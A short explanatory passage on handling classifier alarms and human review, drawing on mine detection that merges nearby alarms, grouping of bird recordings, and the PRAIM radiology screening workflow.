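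In mine detection, too many alarms slow down the vehicle. The system tested by Malof and colleagues merges alarms that are close together, so that one buried object doesn't cause several stops and no suspicious place is ignored. A bird recogniser could similarly group successive unknown recordings from one microphone, and an expert could check a few from each group.

Where grouping isn't possible, a service can add reviewers, accept delays or let the classifier answer more cases. The last option needs a check on the additional errors. In PRAIM, radiologists read every examination, so an unlabelled one went through the usual process. A service that has reduced its staff because it relies on the software's answers can't return to that process as easily.
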